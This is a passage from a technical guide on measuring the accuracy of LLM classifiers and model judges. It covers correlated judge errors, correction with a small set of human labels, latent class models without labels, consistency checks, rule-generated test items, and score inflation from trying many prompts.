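The value of a judge or panel of judges depends on whether its mistakes differ from the classifier's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

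Random picks are a weak baseline, since a question often has one especially tempting wrong answer that would attract people too. But a shared mistake misleads the developer whatever its cause. Models from the same company and models of similar size shared more mistakes, as did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. Newer judges may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common with the classifier.

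Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model supplying the key, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A model used this way marks a wrong answer as right if it made the same mistake, and it can't give credit for a right answer to a question it got wrong.

This can even turn a ranking upside down, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove for yes/no tasks. Suppose the judge labels 90 of 100 items correctly. Classifier A is right on those 90 and on 3 of the others, and classifier B is right on those 90 and on 8 of the others. On the 10 items that the judge mislabelled, every right answer counts as an error:

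| | True score | Score according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 93 | 97 |
| Classifier B | 98 | 92 |

Real classifiers rarely fit this pattern exactly. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to judge ten leading models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the ranking based on its labels was far from the correct order but not a complete reversal of it.

Adding judges improves accuracy less than you might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to shared mistakes, but part of the cause may be that weaker models outvoted the best one.

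*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites Kohli's finding that nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. By the design-effect formula used earlier for near-duplicate test items, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' results.

Gorbett and colleagues also give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

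both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges look for fraud in 10,000 conversations, of which 100 involve fraud. One wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 harmless conversations, and the other wrongly flags 5%. If their errors are independent, both would flag about 50 of the same harmless conversations. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both would flag about 244. If both also correctly flag 85 of the fraudulent conversations, the precision of their joint flags is 63% with independent errors and 26% with correlated ones.

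A common remedy is to choose judges from different companies. If that lowered the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2, the two judges would still agree on about 179 harmless conversations. Halving both judges' error rates would do more, leaving about 113. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading the models' judgements from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the activations a different way, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the models' written answers, as many as 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. Some of these models are very small, so a pair of frontier judges should do better, but a developer can't tell from their agreement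 how much better.

### Correcting the judge with 300 human labels

A small set of trusted labels can show how far off an accuracy estimate is when it relies on a model judge. Suppose a classifier decides whether support requests are urgent, and its answers match the judge's on 93% of 10,000 requests. The 95% interval is narrow, 92.5% to 93.5%, because it reflects only the uncertainty from sampling requests.

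People then carefully label 300 requests from the same traffic, chosen at random, and the judge labels those too. According to the judge, the classifier is right on 92% of the 300. According to the people, it is right on 88%. The judge and the people disagree on 24 requests, or 8%:

| | Judge: classifier right | Judge: classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: classifier right | 258 | 6 | 264 |
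| People: classifier wrong | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Total | 276 | 24 | 300 |

The judge agrees with people 92% of the time but misses half of the classifier's errors.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology, uses the judge's two error rates. It is the same formula that earlier estimated the prevalence of fraud from the share of flagged conversations. Let T be the share of wrong answers that the judge marks as wrong, and F the share of right answers that it marks as wrong. Then:

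true error rate = (error rate according to the judge − F) / (T − F)

Here T is 18/36, or 50%, and F is 6/264, or 2.3%. The classifier's error rate on the 10,000 requests is 7% according to the judge. The formula gives a corrected error rate of (7% − 2.3%) / (50% − 2.3%), or 9.9%, so the corrected accuracy is 90.1%.

This estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 1.9 points for the 300 human labels alone, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge. The correction divides by T − F, which magnifies every error in the other figures. If the judge marked as wrong 30% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, a one-point error in the 20% figure would change the estimated error rate by about nine points. If T and F were equal, the judge's verdicts would contain no information about the classifier's errors, and the formula would divide by zero.

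The correction also doesn't use the fact that people found errors in 12% of the 300 answers. Its advantage is that it needs only T and F, so the trusted sample can contain a larger share of wrong answers than the full set does, as long as the developer chose randomly among the right answers and among the wrong ones.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same data more directly. It starts from the judge's figure for the large set and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the small one:

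corrected accuracy = judge's figure on the large set + (people's figure − judge's figure on the small set)

This gives 93% + (88% − 92%), or 89%. The method doesn't require a good judge. If the judge overstates accuracy by 4 points on average, the small set will show roughly that difference, and the correction removes it.

The standard error has a part for each set. The judge's figure on 10,000 requests has a variance of 0.93 × 0.07 / 10,000. On the small set, the difference for each request is 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of 0.08 − 0.04², or 0.0784. So:

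standard error = √(0.93 × 0.07 / 10,000 + 0.0784 / 300) = 1.6 points

The 95% interval is therefore about 86% to 92%, compared with 84% to 92% from the human labels alone. People would have had to label about 390 requests to get the same precision without the judge.

A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. In this example the best weight is about two-thirds, which gives an estimate of 88.7% with a standard error of 1.55 points. That is about as precise as an estimate from 440 human labels. With the best weight, the method is never less precise than using the human labels alone.

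Those 140 extra labels would cost about $23 at 30 seconds each and $20 an hour, so the judge saves money only if 10,000 verdicts cost less than that, or less than about a quarter of a cent each. Jev costs far less, but a frontier model that reasons at length about each request may cost more. If each trusted label takes an expert ten minutes at $60 an hour, the same 140 labels would cost $1,400, and even an expensive judge may save money.

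### Why the gain is small

About 98% of the variance in the corrected estimate comes from the 300 labelled requests. A million more verdicts from the judge would hardly reduce it. Dorner and colleagues show that the largest possible gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts on the classifier's answers and people's verdicts:

largest gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, ρ is 0.57 and the largest gain is 1.49, so the 300 human labels can't be worth more than about 446, however many requests the judge labels.

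Their main result is that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is no more accurate than the classifier. The gain is then at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This limit holds for any unbiased estimate from random samples of yes/no verdicts.

Suppose the classifier and the judge are each wrong on 5 of 100 items. If they are wrong on the same five, the judge finds no errors and is useless for estimating the error rate. In the best case, the judge catches all five of the classifier's errors and makes its own mistakes on other items. Even then, five of the ten answers it marks as wrong are right, and the gain is 1.9.

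The limit of two doesn't apply to the urgent requests, because the judge is wrong on fewer of them (8%) than the classifier (12%). If a judge's error rate is ε times the classifier's, the limit is 2/ε, which is 3 here. The actual gain is only 1.3 to 1.5 because the judge misses half of the classifier's errors.

Gains in practice are also modest. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found possible gains above a factor of 2 only when a leading model judged a far weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped somewhat. In the earlier applications they reviewed, the method rarely added more than 50% to the effective number of labels and never doubled it.

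A judge that usually agrees with people can still misestimate a classifier's score. If they agree on 85% of items, its estimate can be up to 15 points too high or too low. The judge may also overestimate one classifier's score and underestimate another's, so even 99% agreement guarantees the correct ranking only if the true scores differ by more than 2 points.

The gain can be large when judging is much easier than classifying. For example, the classifier might have to decide from the customer's first message, while the judge sees the rest of the conversation, where the customer explains that the office has no power. If the judge and people then differ on only 1% of requests, equally often in each direction, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points. Without the judge, that would take about 2,400 human labels. A developer who runs a small, cheap classifier and judges it with a frontier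 model may get part of this benefit.

### Testing whether the error rate is low enough

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that the error rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, present a test for this that allows for an unreliable judge. It starts by assuming that the classifier's error rate is at or above the limit, and it certifies the classifier only if the judge finds so few errors that this assumption becomes implausible. Suppose the limit is 15%:

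1. Estimate T and F from the human labels, as before. They are 50% and 2.3%.
2. Work out what error rate the judge would report if the true rate were exactly 15%. This is F + (T − F) × 15%, or 9.4%.
3. Lower that threshold to allow for chance, both in the judge's large sample and in the estimates of T and F.
4. Certify the classifier if the judge's reported error rate is below the lowered threshold.

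With L for the limit, N for the number of requests that the judge labelled, and w and r for the numbers of wrong and right answers in the trusted sample, the lowered threshold is:

threshold = c − z × √(c(1 − c)/N + L² × T(1 − T)/w + (1 − L)² × F(1 − F)/r)

Here c is the 9.4% from step 2, and z is 1.645 for a 5% risk of certifying a classifier that is exactly at the limit. The threshold is 6.96%. The judge's figure of 7% is just above the threshold, so the classifier fails.

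If the developer knew T and F exactly, the last two terms under the root would disappear, the threshold would be about 8.9%, and the classifier would pass easily. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap". In the example, it comes mostly from uncertainty in T, which is estimated from only 36 wrong answers. The formula also relies on a normal approximation, so it needs the same caution as the normal interval when the trusted sample has only a few errors.

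Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers. It can detect a good classifier more often than a test on the human labels alone if the judge is good enough, but does worse if the judge is weak. Prediction-powered inference generally had more power than this method, and it would certify the classifier in the example, since its one-sided 95% upper limit for the error rate is 13.7%. With Feng and colleagues' method, however, the developer learns T and F, and can see that this judge misses half the errors and needs replacing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into its estimate, and lets them differ between parts of the data.

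### When the labels feed into another analysis

Researchers often want labels to answer a further question, such as whether fraud is more common in one language than another. A judge that misses more fraud in Spanish than in English can distort that comparison. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues published in 2023, corrects for this. Haman describes it as combining cheap model labels with a smaller set of trusted ones to produce estimates that are unbiased in large samples.

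Each item that people labelled gets an adjusted value:

adjusted label = judge's label + (human label − judge's label) / chance of selection

Every other item keeps the judge's label. Suppose the judge flags 500 of 5,000 Spanish conversations as fraud, and each conversation has a 5% chance of going to a person. People read about 250 of them and find 10 cases that the judge missed and 2 false alarms. Each correction counts 20 times, so the estimated number of cases is 500 + (10 − 2) × 20, or 660. The estimated share of fraud rises from 10% to 13.2%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. The researcher can do the same for English and compare the two, or put the adjusted labels into a regression.

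As in the sampling designs described earlier, items can have different chances of selection, as long as the researcher knows each chance and none is zero.

### Where the human labels have to come from

All these methods assume that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the trusted sample as on the rest of the data. To ensure this, the developer has to draw the trusted sample at random from the data the estimate covers and correct for any unequal chances of selection.

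Suppose the 300 human labels come from last year's support requests, on which the judge overstated the classifier's accuracy by 4 points. This year the company has a new product, and the judge overstates accuracy by 9 points because it and the classifier mislabel the same complaints. The corrected estimate is still 89%, but the true accuracy is 84%. The interval of 86% to 92% misses it because it doesn't account for the change in the judge's error.

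Labelling only the items on which the judge and classifier disagree also fails, for the same reason as the one-sided rechecking described earlier. In the sample of 300, it would leave the 18 shared mistakes uncorrected and raise the classifier's measured accuracy from 92% to 94%, although its true accuracy is 88%.

People also have to label the sample without seeing the judge's answers. Haman cites experiments in which seeing a model's suggestions changed annotators' labels on subjective tasks. In those experiments, using the changed labels as the reference could inflate a model's measured performance. If the annotators in the example had accepted the judge's answer on 12 of the 18 shared mistakes, the figure from their labels would have been 92%, and the correction would have left the judge's 93% unchanged.

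## What can be tested without any trusted labels?

Sometimes a developer can't get even 300 trusted labels. The conversations may be in a language that nobody at the company reads, or the few experts who could judge them may have no time. The developer can still learn something by comparing several models' labels, by asking one model the same question in different ways, or by writing test items whose correct labels follow from a rule.

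### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose three models label the same 1,000 conversations, half of which involve fraud. Suppose also that each model is equally accurate on both halves and that the models make their mistakes independently. If all three have accuracy a, each pair agrees on a share a² + (1 − a)² of the conversations, as in the earlier calculation for human annotators. If every pair agrees on 82%, the developer can work out without any correct labels that each model is 90% accurate, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

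The models don't have to be equally accurate. Let c be 2 × agreement − 1 for a pair of models. With independent errors, c₁₂ equals (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1), and the three pairs together give:

(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

If the pairs agree on 86%, 77% and 74% of conversations, the values of c are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, and the models are 95%, 90% and 80% accurate. Two models wouldn't be enough, because one agreement rate can't determine two accuracies. Two models that are each right 10% of the time would agree on 82% of conversations, as would two that are each right 90% of the time, so the developer has to assume that the models are right more than half the time.

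This is a simple latent class model, which treats the true label as a hidden ("latent") quantity. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. It gives each labeller a separate recall and specificity and doesn't require balanced classes. In outline, it works like this:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional label for each item.
2. Calculate the prevalence and each labeller's recall and specificity as if those labels were right.
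3. Use these figures to calculate the probability that each item is positive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the probabilities in place of the provisional labels, until the figures stop changing.

The probabilities can differ a lot from a simple vote. Suppose three labellers each have a recall and specificity of 90%, and two of them flag a conversation. The probability of fraud is 90% at 50% prevalence, but 8% at 1% prevalence. If all three flag the conversation at 1% prevalence, the probability is 88%.

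Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if both are used on two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the three assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must have the same recall and specificity in both, and the tests' errors must be independent once the animal's true status is fixed. With r for recall, s for specificity and p for prevalence, the share of animals that test positive on both is:

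both positive = r₁r₂p + (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − p)

The other three combinations of results have similar formulas. The four shares add up to 100%, so each population gives three independent figures. Two populations give six, which is just enough to estimate the six unknowns: two recalls, two specificities and two prevalences.

The fraud developer could run two classifiers on free and paid accounts if fraud is more common in one group. But if fraudsters with paid accounts write more subtly, the classifiers will have lower recall on those accounts, which breaks the second assumption. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for model judges, whose error rates on one AI agent don't in general apply to another.

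### When the labellers make the same mistakes

Now suppose the three models are all wrong on the same 100 of the 1,000 conversations. They agree on all 1,000, so the formula gives each an accuracy of 100% instead of 90%.

The method also overestimates accuracy, though by less, when the models share only some of their mistakes. If 50 of each model's 100 mistakes are common to all three and the rest are independent, each pair agrees on about 90.5% of conversations and the estimated accuracy is 95%. In effect, the method counts only the mistakes that the models don't share. Real models share many mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that three frontier judges from different companies made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

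A developer with only three labellers can't test whether their errors are independent. Three yes/no labels can form eight patterns, which supply seven separate figures, and all seven are needed to estimate the model's seven unknowns (the prevalence, three recalls and three specificities). A fourth labeller provides spare data, but *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that the analyst then has to know which tests depend on each other. Medical tests can depend on each other because they measure the same substance in the blood, or because they all miss mild cases. Language models may likewise all miss subtle fraud.

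Disagreement within a panel of judges is a useful warning sign, but it can't reveal mistakes that all the judges share. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that one common measure of disagreement is zero for every unanimous panel, whether the panel is right or wrong.

In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independent errors biased the estimates, but was still much better than treating an imperfect medical test as perfect. This may not hold for language models. In the example with half-shared mistakes, a developer who used one model's labels as the truth would measure the others' accuracy as 90.5%, while the latent class model gives 95%. The true accuracy is 90%.

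### Asking the same model ten times

A developer with only one model might ask it the same question ten times and treat the answers as if they came from ten labellers. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this idea on seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments, which were checked against human labels.

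A model that misjudges an item once usually misjudges it again. In the half of the study with balanced classes, the correlation ρ between two judgments of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the design-effect formula used earlier for near-duplicate test items, ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even a thousand judgments would add little, because the equivalent number of independent judgments can't exceed 1/ρ.

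The ordinary latent class model assumes independent judgments, so it misreads this pattern. Most items get either no "yes" answers or ten, and the model takes such consistency as a sign of accuracy. Zhang and Martinez replaced it with a beta-binomial model, in which each item has its own chance of a "yes". For k "yes" answers out of n:

k ~ (1 − p) × BetaBin(n, fm, (1 − f)m) + p × BetaBin(n, rm, (1 − r)m), with m = (1 − ρ)/ρ

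Here p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The chance of a "yes" varies around r for positive items and around f for negative ones. The larger ρ is, the more these chances cluster near 0 and 1. On the balanced data, the two models' 95% intervals compare as follows:

| | Ordinary model | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the prevalence from human labels | 62% | 90% |
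| Intervals containing the false-positive rate | 0% | 90% |
| Average width of the interval for the false-positive rate | 4 points | 53 points |

The new intervals represent the uncertainty far better, but an interval 53 points wide is of little use to a developer. On the harder, unbalanced data, only 57% of the new intervals contained the false-positive rate.

The method needs at least five judgments per item and a model that answers "yes" more often for positive items than for negative ones. In seven of the 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the model didn't meet the second condition, and the method ranked items worse than guessing. The estimated prevalence was off by an average of 2.7 points when the gap between recall and false-positive rate was above 0.8, and by 33.5 points when the gap was below 0.2.

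A developer can't tell which case applies without some labels, and Zhang and Martinez recommend labelling a small sample first to estimate the gap. Where the gap was about 0.16, revealing the true labels of five to seven items cut the average error in prevalence from 28.6 points to 3.0. This result somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers used the true labels to choose a sample with the right mix of classes.

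No statistical model can fully correct for mistakes that a language model repeats every time. In one simulation with ρ = 0.9, the false-positive and false-negative rates added up to 25 percentage points, but the beta-binomial model's average estimate of that sum was about 6 points.

### Asking a model to show that it knows the category

Two other methods ask the model to produce examples of a category as well as recognise them. The economist Anne Lundgaard Hansen proposed one in a Federal Reserve working paper. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, treats a label as valid if a model can use it to write something close to the original text:

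1. The model labels a text, for example as "negative".
2. It writes 100 new texts of the same kind with that label.
3. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, measures how similar the original is to the new texts.
4. The label fails if this similarity is in the lowest 5% of what texts written for that label would get.

The result counts only if the model passes two other tests. It must give its own new texts the intended label at least 90% of the time, and texts written for different labels must be clearly different. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed both tests for positive, neutral and negative sentiment in five financial passages. With a five-point scale, it gave its own "mostly negative" texts that label only 5% to 7% of the time.

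Hansen then applied the method to two samples of 100 sentences from financial news. In the sample that had divided human annotators, 68% of the labels passed and 65% matched the human labels. In the other sample, 82% passed and 92% matched. These similar totals don't show that the method catches incorrect labels, since it passed about half of the labels where Claude chose "positive" and people chose "neutral". Hansen argues that Claude was often right about these, because the news could affect a share price, but someone who trusts the human labels would conclude that the test misses many errors.

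The method also misses errors that cancel out, as when a model confuses the same two labels both when classifying text and when writing examples. Hansen considers this very unlikely, but a model that misunderstands a category could easily do something similar. A model that takes "help with fraud" to include victims' questions will label them as fraud and may write similar questions when asked for examples of fraud, so the method can miss the wrong label. Models may also refuse to write examples of harmful categories.

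De Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, borrows from cryptography, where one party can prove that it knows a secret without revealing it. The method requires a rubric, meaning a list of yes/no criteria, and assumes that the true label follows from the answers to them. For each item, the model under test (the evaluator) has to produce a similar item and a label. A second program (the verifier) randomly picks one of two challenges:

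- Each criterion's result on some part of the original must have a match in the new item.
- The whole rubric must give the same answers for the new item as for the original.

This repeats for r rounds, and one failure ends the attempt. De Wynter proves that an evaluator that doesn't know the labelling rule goes undetected with probability (1/4)^r, or about 1.6% after three rounds.

In the experiments, the success rate was much higher for familiar rules than for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's o3-mini passed 81% of items when it had the right rubric for strings of zeros and ones, but 28% when the strings followed a different rubric. In a test on 1,015 chatbot answers translated into West Frisian, which has very little labelled data, GPT-4.1 passed 86% to 88% of items with the right rubric and about 1% with the wrong one.

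However, a high success rate doesn't mean high accuracy. A decision tree, a simple statistical classifier, passed on 100% of the strings from the familiar task but labelled only 62% of them correctly. In the West Frisian test, GPT-4.1 was both evaluator and verifier, with different prompts that de Wynter had chosen using cases with known labels. If both prompts lead the model to misread a criterion in the same way, extra rounds won't expose the mistake. De Wynter also warns that the strength of the guarantee is limited by the quality of the rubric.

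### Questions that should get the same answer

A developer can check a classifier's consistency by rewording the definition or reordering the options, which shouldn't change the answer, or by asking the opposite question, which should reverse it.

Consistency checks need no labels because two conflicting answers can't both be right. Suppose two wordings of a yes/no question give different answers on 10% of conversations. Exactly one wording is wrong on each of those, so their error rates add up to at least 10%, and at least one wording has an error rate of 5% or more. The check puts no upper limit on the error rates, because both wordings could be wrong on any of the conversations where they agree.

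A classifier that never flags anything will pass the rewording and reordering checks perfectly. Asking the opposite question exposes it, because it answers "no" both to "Does the user want help with fraud?" and to "Is this request free of fraud?". If the classifier returns probabilities, the two should fit this rule:

P(yes to the question) + P(yes to its opposite) = 1

*TypedBench* asked models whether a customer was angry and then whether the message was free of anger. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and Jev's sum was off by only about 0.02 on average. The negation had little effect on the answers from two versions of Laya, a small open model. Their accuracy was 84% and 90% on the original question but only 10% to 28% on its opposites.

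The developer has to make sure that the two questions are opposites. Jev recognised phishing emails with 99% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 76% when the question was "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?". Part of that drop may come from the word "safe", since a message can be free of phishing and still be unsafe to rely on.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how the order of options affects models' answers. The study tested two versions of Jev, 12 imitations of it and six chat models on 1,700 difficult exam questions with four to 32 options each. Every model saw each question with its options in the original order, in reverse and in six random orders.

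Jev's accuracy was close to 50% in every order and varied by less than two points, which looks stable. But when the researchers reversed the options, Jev 1.14 lost 113 correct answers and gained 120 others, so the changes almost cancelled out. These are the results over all eight orders:

| | Two versions of Jev | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Initially correct answers that became wrong at least once | 27.0% to 27.8% | about 11% to 48% |
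| Questions with the same answer in all eight orders | 57.7% to 59.1% | 35.0% to 80.9% |
| Share of those unchanging answers that were wrong | 36.7% to 37.9% | 17.8% to 21.5% |

Most of Jev's changes came from the reordering. When Song and colleagues sent the same order eight times, only about 9% of Jev's initially correct answers became wrong.

The last row of the table shows why consistency alone isn't evidence of correctness. When Jev gave the same answer in all eight orders, that answer was wrong more than a third of the time. When the order stayed fixed, its imitations gave the same answer all eight times on at least 92% of questions, but that answer was wrong on 49% to 72% of all questions.

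Consistency carried some information, since Jev's unchanging answers were right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for all its answers. On an easier set of exam questions, 91% to 92% of its unchanging answers were right. But a developer without labels doesn't know whether a task is more like the easy set or the hard one.

A fraud classifier may be less sensitive to the order of the answer options, because a yes/no question has only two possible orders and the answer is usually in the text. If the developer can read even 50 conversations, the ones where the classifier's answer changes are a good place to look for problems with the prompt, but they can't be used to estimate accuracy.

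### Items whose label is known from the start

A developer can also choose the label first and write the item to fit it. Software engineers test individual functions this way, and researchers adopted the idea for language. HateCheck, an example from 2021, groups short test sentences by the ability they require. Some contain a hateful statement that the writer negates, and others quote hate speech to condemn it. A detector that reacts to hateful words alone will do badly on both groups, and the separate scores show which abilities it lacks.

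*TypedBench* produces such items by program. It has seven generators, each with its own rules:

| Generator | One of its questions | How the label follows |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | What priority, from 0 to 4? | Add points for urgency, anger and customer tier |
| Phishing emails | Is this phishing? | Yes, if any of five warning signs is present |
| Passage relevance | Which passage answers the query? | The one that states the requested fact |
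| Log triage | Should an engineer be called? | Yes, if severity is at least 2 and the system is in production |
| Policy compliance | Which clause does the request break? | Each request breaks one clause or none |
| Guardrail intent | Is the message harmless, or which kind of attack is it? | The method of attack decides |
| Multilingual tickets | What priority, from 0 to 4? | The ticket rule, applied in German, Spanish, French and Hindi |

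Each generator starts from templates tagged with the relevant facts, such as whether the customer has lost access to the service. It fills in names, dates and amounts, varies the tone, and then computes the label. In one ticket, a customer with an "enterprise" account asks for a change of email address, can still log in, and ends with an angry demand. The ticket gets 1 point for urgency, 1 for anger and 1 for the account tier, so its priority is 3.

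*TypedBench* uses automatic tests to check whether each text contains the clues the rule needs, which guards against texts that don't fit their labels. The program can also generate new items at any time, so a model can't have memorised them.

The generators also make controlled variants of the tickets, each paired with the original. One variant, mentioned earlier, leaves out the customer's tier so that two priorities fit equally well. The others work as follows:

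- In 5% of items, the program replaces the stored label with a wrong one and leaves the text alone. A model that matched these false labels would be getting information from somewhere other than the text.
- Some tickets get an irrelevant line, such as a mention of an old problem with another company. This lowered Jev's accuracy by half a point at most.
- Some tickets are in capitals, contain typing errors or have Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. The largest effect on Jev was a loss of six points, from capitals.
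- Some questions lack the correct option. When "none of the above" was available instead, Jev chose it only 56% of the time, compared with 93% to 98% for Kev, a family of open models with the same interface.

### One rule in six wordings

*TypedBench* states the priority rule in one standard wording and five paraphrases that mean the same thing, without changing the tickets or the correct answers.

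| Model | Lowest accuracy | Median | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 70.8% | 87.4% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Kev-9B | 47.6% | 56.5% | 66.0% |

Jev was the best model by a wide margin, but its accuracy varied by 24 points depending on the wording. A developer who tested Jev with its worst wording and Gemma with its best would find no difference between them. Wordings designed to mislead, such as one that calls 1 "the typical answer", lowered Jev's accuracy further.

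Many of the other questions were too easy to show differences between the stronger models. Simple keyword rules sent 99% of tickets to the right team, so a high score on that task is weak evidence that a model can follow a policy.

### What templates leave out

Labels that follow from a rule can still be doubtful if the rule has gaps. When Claude Fable 5.1 answered samples from six of the seven generators, it matched every label except ten of the 330 for guardrail intent. All ten came from three templates whose labels the stated rule doesn't settle, such as a role-play request about picking locks.

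A bigger problem is that the texts are repetitive. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, answered every test question correctly after being trained on other items from the ticket and phishing generators, even though it was never given the rules. The phishing generator can produce only about 590 different texts, ignoring digits, and 3,930 of the 6,000 emails generated for training had to be removed because they duplicated test items.

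*TypedBench* takes the perfect score as proof that every label can be learned. The score also means that any classifier trained on such items can use the templates as a shortcut. A prompted classifier's score is still evidence of whether it can apply a written rule.

Even then, the 500 support tickets come from only 15 templates. If these are about equally common, each accounts for nearly 7 points of accuracy, and Jev's 24-point range could come from three or four kinds of request that it classifies differently under different wordings. The range holds for these tickets, but other templates could give a much smaller or larger one.

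The fraud developer could build a small test of this kind from pairs of conversations that differ in one important fact. In one, the user asks for a message that pretends to come from a bank. In the other, the user pastes the same message and asks whether it is genuine. A classifier that flags both is probably detecting the topic of fraud instead of a request for help committing it. Thirty pairs, each about a different scam, would show whether this mistake is common among the cases the developer thought of. Like other hand-picked examples, they wouldn't measure recall on live traffic.

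## How much do the prompt, the threshold and repeated testing change the score?

Suppose the fraud classifier gets 22 of those 30 pairs right. The developer reads the eight failures, adds a sentence to the prompt, runs the pairs again and gets 26. After a few more rounds, the classifier gets all 30. The prompt is probably better, but 30 out of 30 is a poor guide to how the classifier would do on new pairs, because the developer kept editing until it got these right. The same thing happens less visibly when someone tries several prompts on a test set and reports the best score.

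### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the developer tests each one on the same 200 conversations. Each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 points. If the prompts make their mistakes independently, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above 90%, so the developer can expect to report about 94%. For other numbers, a good approximation is:

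expected best score = a + c × √(a(1 − a)(1 − ρ) / n)

Here a is the true accuracy shared by all the prompts, n is the number of items and ρ is the correlation between the prompts' mistakes. The factor c grows slowly with the number of prompts, from 1.16 for 5 prompts to 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

Prompts for the same model usually share most of their mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together and the best score beats the others by less. At a correlation of 0.7, any two of these prompts share 73% of their mistakes.

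| Prompts tried | 200 items, independent mistakes | 200 items, correlation 0.7 | 1,000 items, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 92.9% | 91.3% |

Picking the prompt with the highest score is still sensible because real prompts differ in quality. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 prompts vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and their mistakes are independent. On 200 items, the winner will score about 94.4% on average, but its true accuracy will be only about 90.8%. The developer would report a gain of about 4.4 points over the average prompt, when the actual gain is about 0.8.

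The formula covers prompts that someone wrote before seeing any results. A developer who reads the failures and edits the prompt to fix them can inflate the score much further. In the extreme case, the developer pastes the failed conversations into the prompt with their correct labels. Any other choice the developer makes by looking at the score can also inflate it, including the choice of model or threshold and the decision to drop an item as "unclear".

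### Keeping some labels back

The standard remedy is to split the labelled data before writing any prompts. The developer tests on one part, the development set, as often as necessary and doesn't use the other, the final set, until the prompt, model and threshold are fixed. Splitting 400 labelled conversations in half makes the score slightly less precise, widening the 95% interval for an accuracy of 90% from 87–93% to 85–93%, but it keeps selection from inflating the score. Near-duplicates have to go in the same part, because another version of a scam from the development set isn't really new.

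A sealed test set can serve as the final test only once. If the score is disappointing and the developer revises the prompt, the set becomes development data, and the next final test needs fresh labels. A developer with live traffic can label examples from the following month.

A looser rule allows a few looks at the test set. In the example above, the best score from three prompts tested on 200 items is too high by at most about 1.8 points on average. For this limit to hold, someone has to count the looks, and the developer should see only the total score each time, because a developer who sees which items failed may edit the prompt to fix them.

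If there is no sealed set, the developer can at least widen the confidence interval. One simple method divides the interval's 5% error rate by the number of prompts tried. For a score of 188 out of 200, allowing for 20 prompts widens the interval from 90–97% to 87–97%. This method again covers only prompts written in advance.

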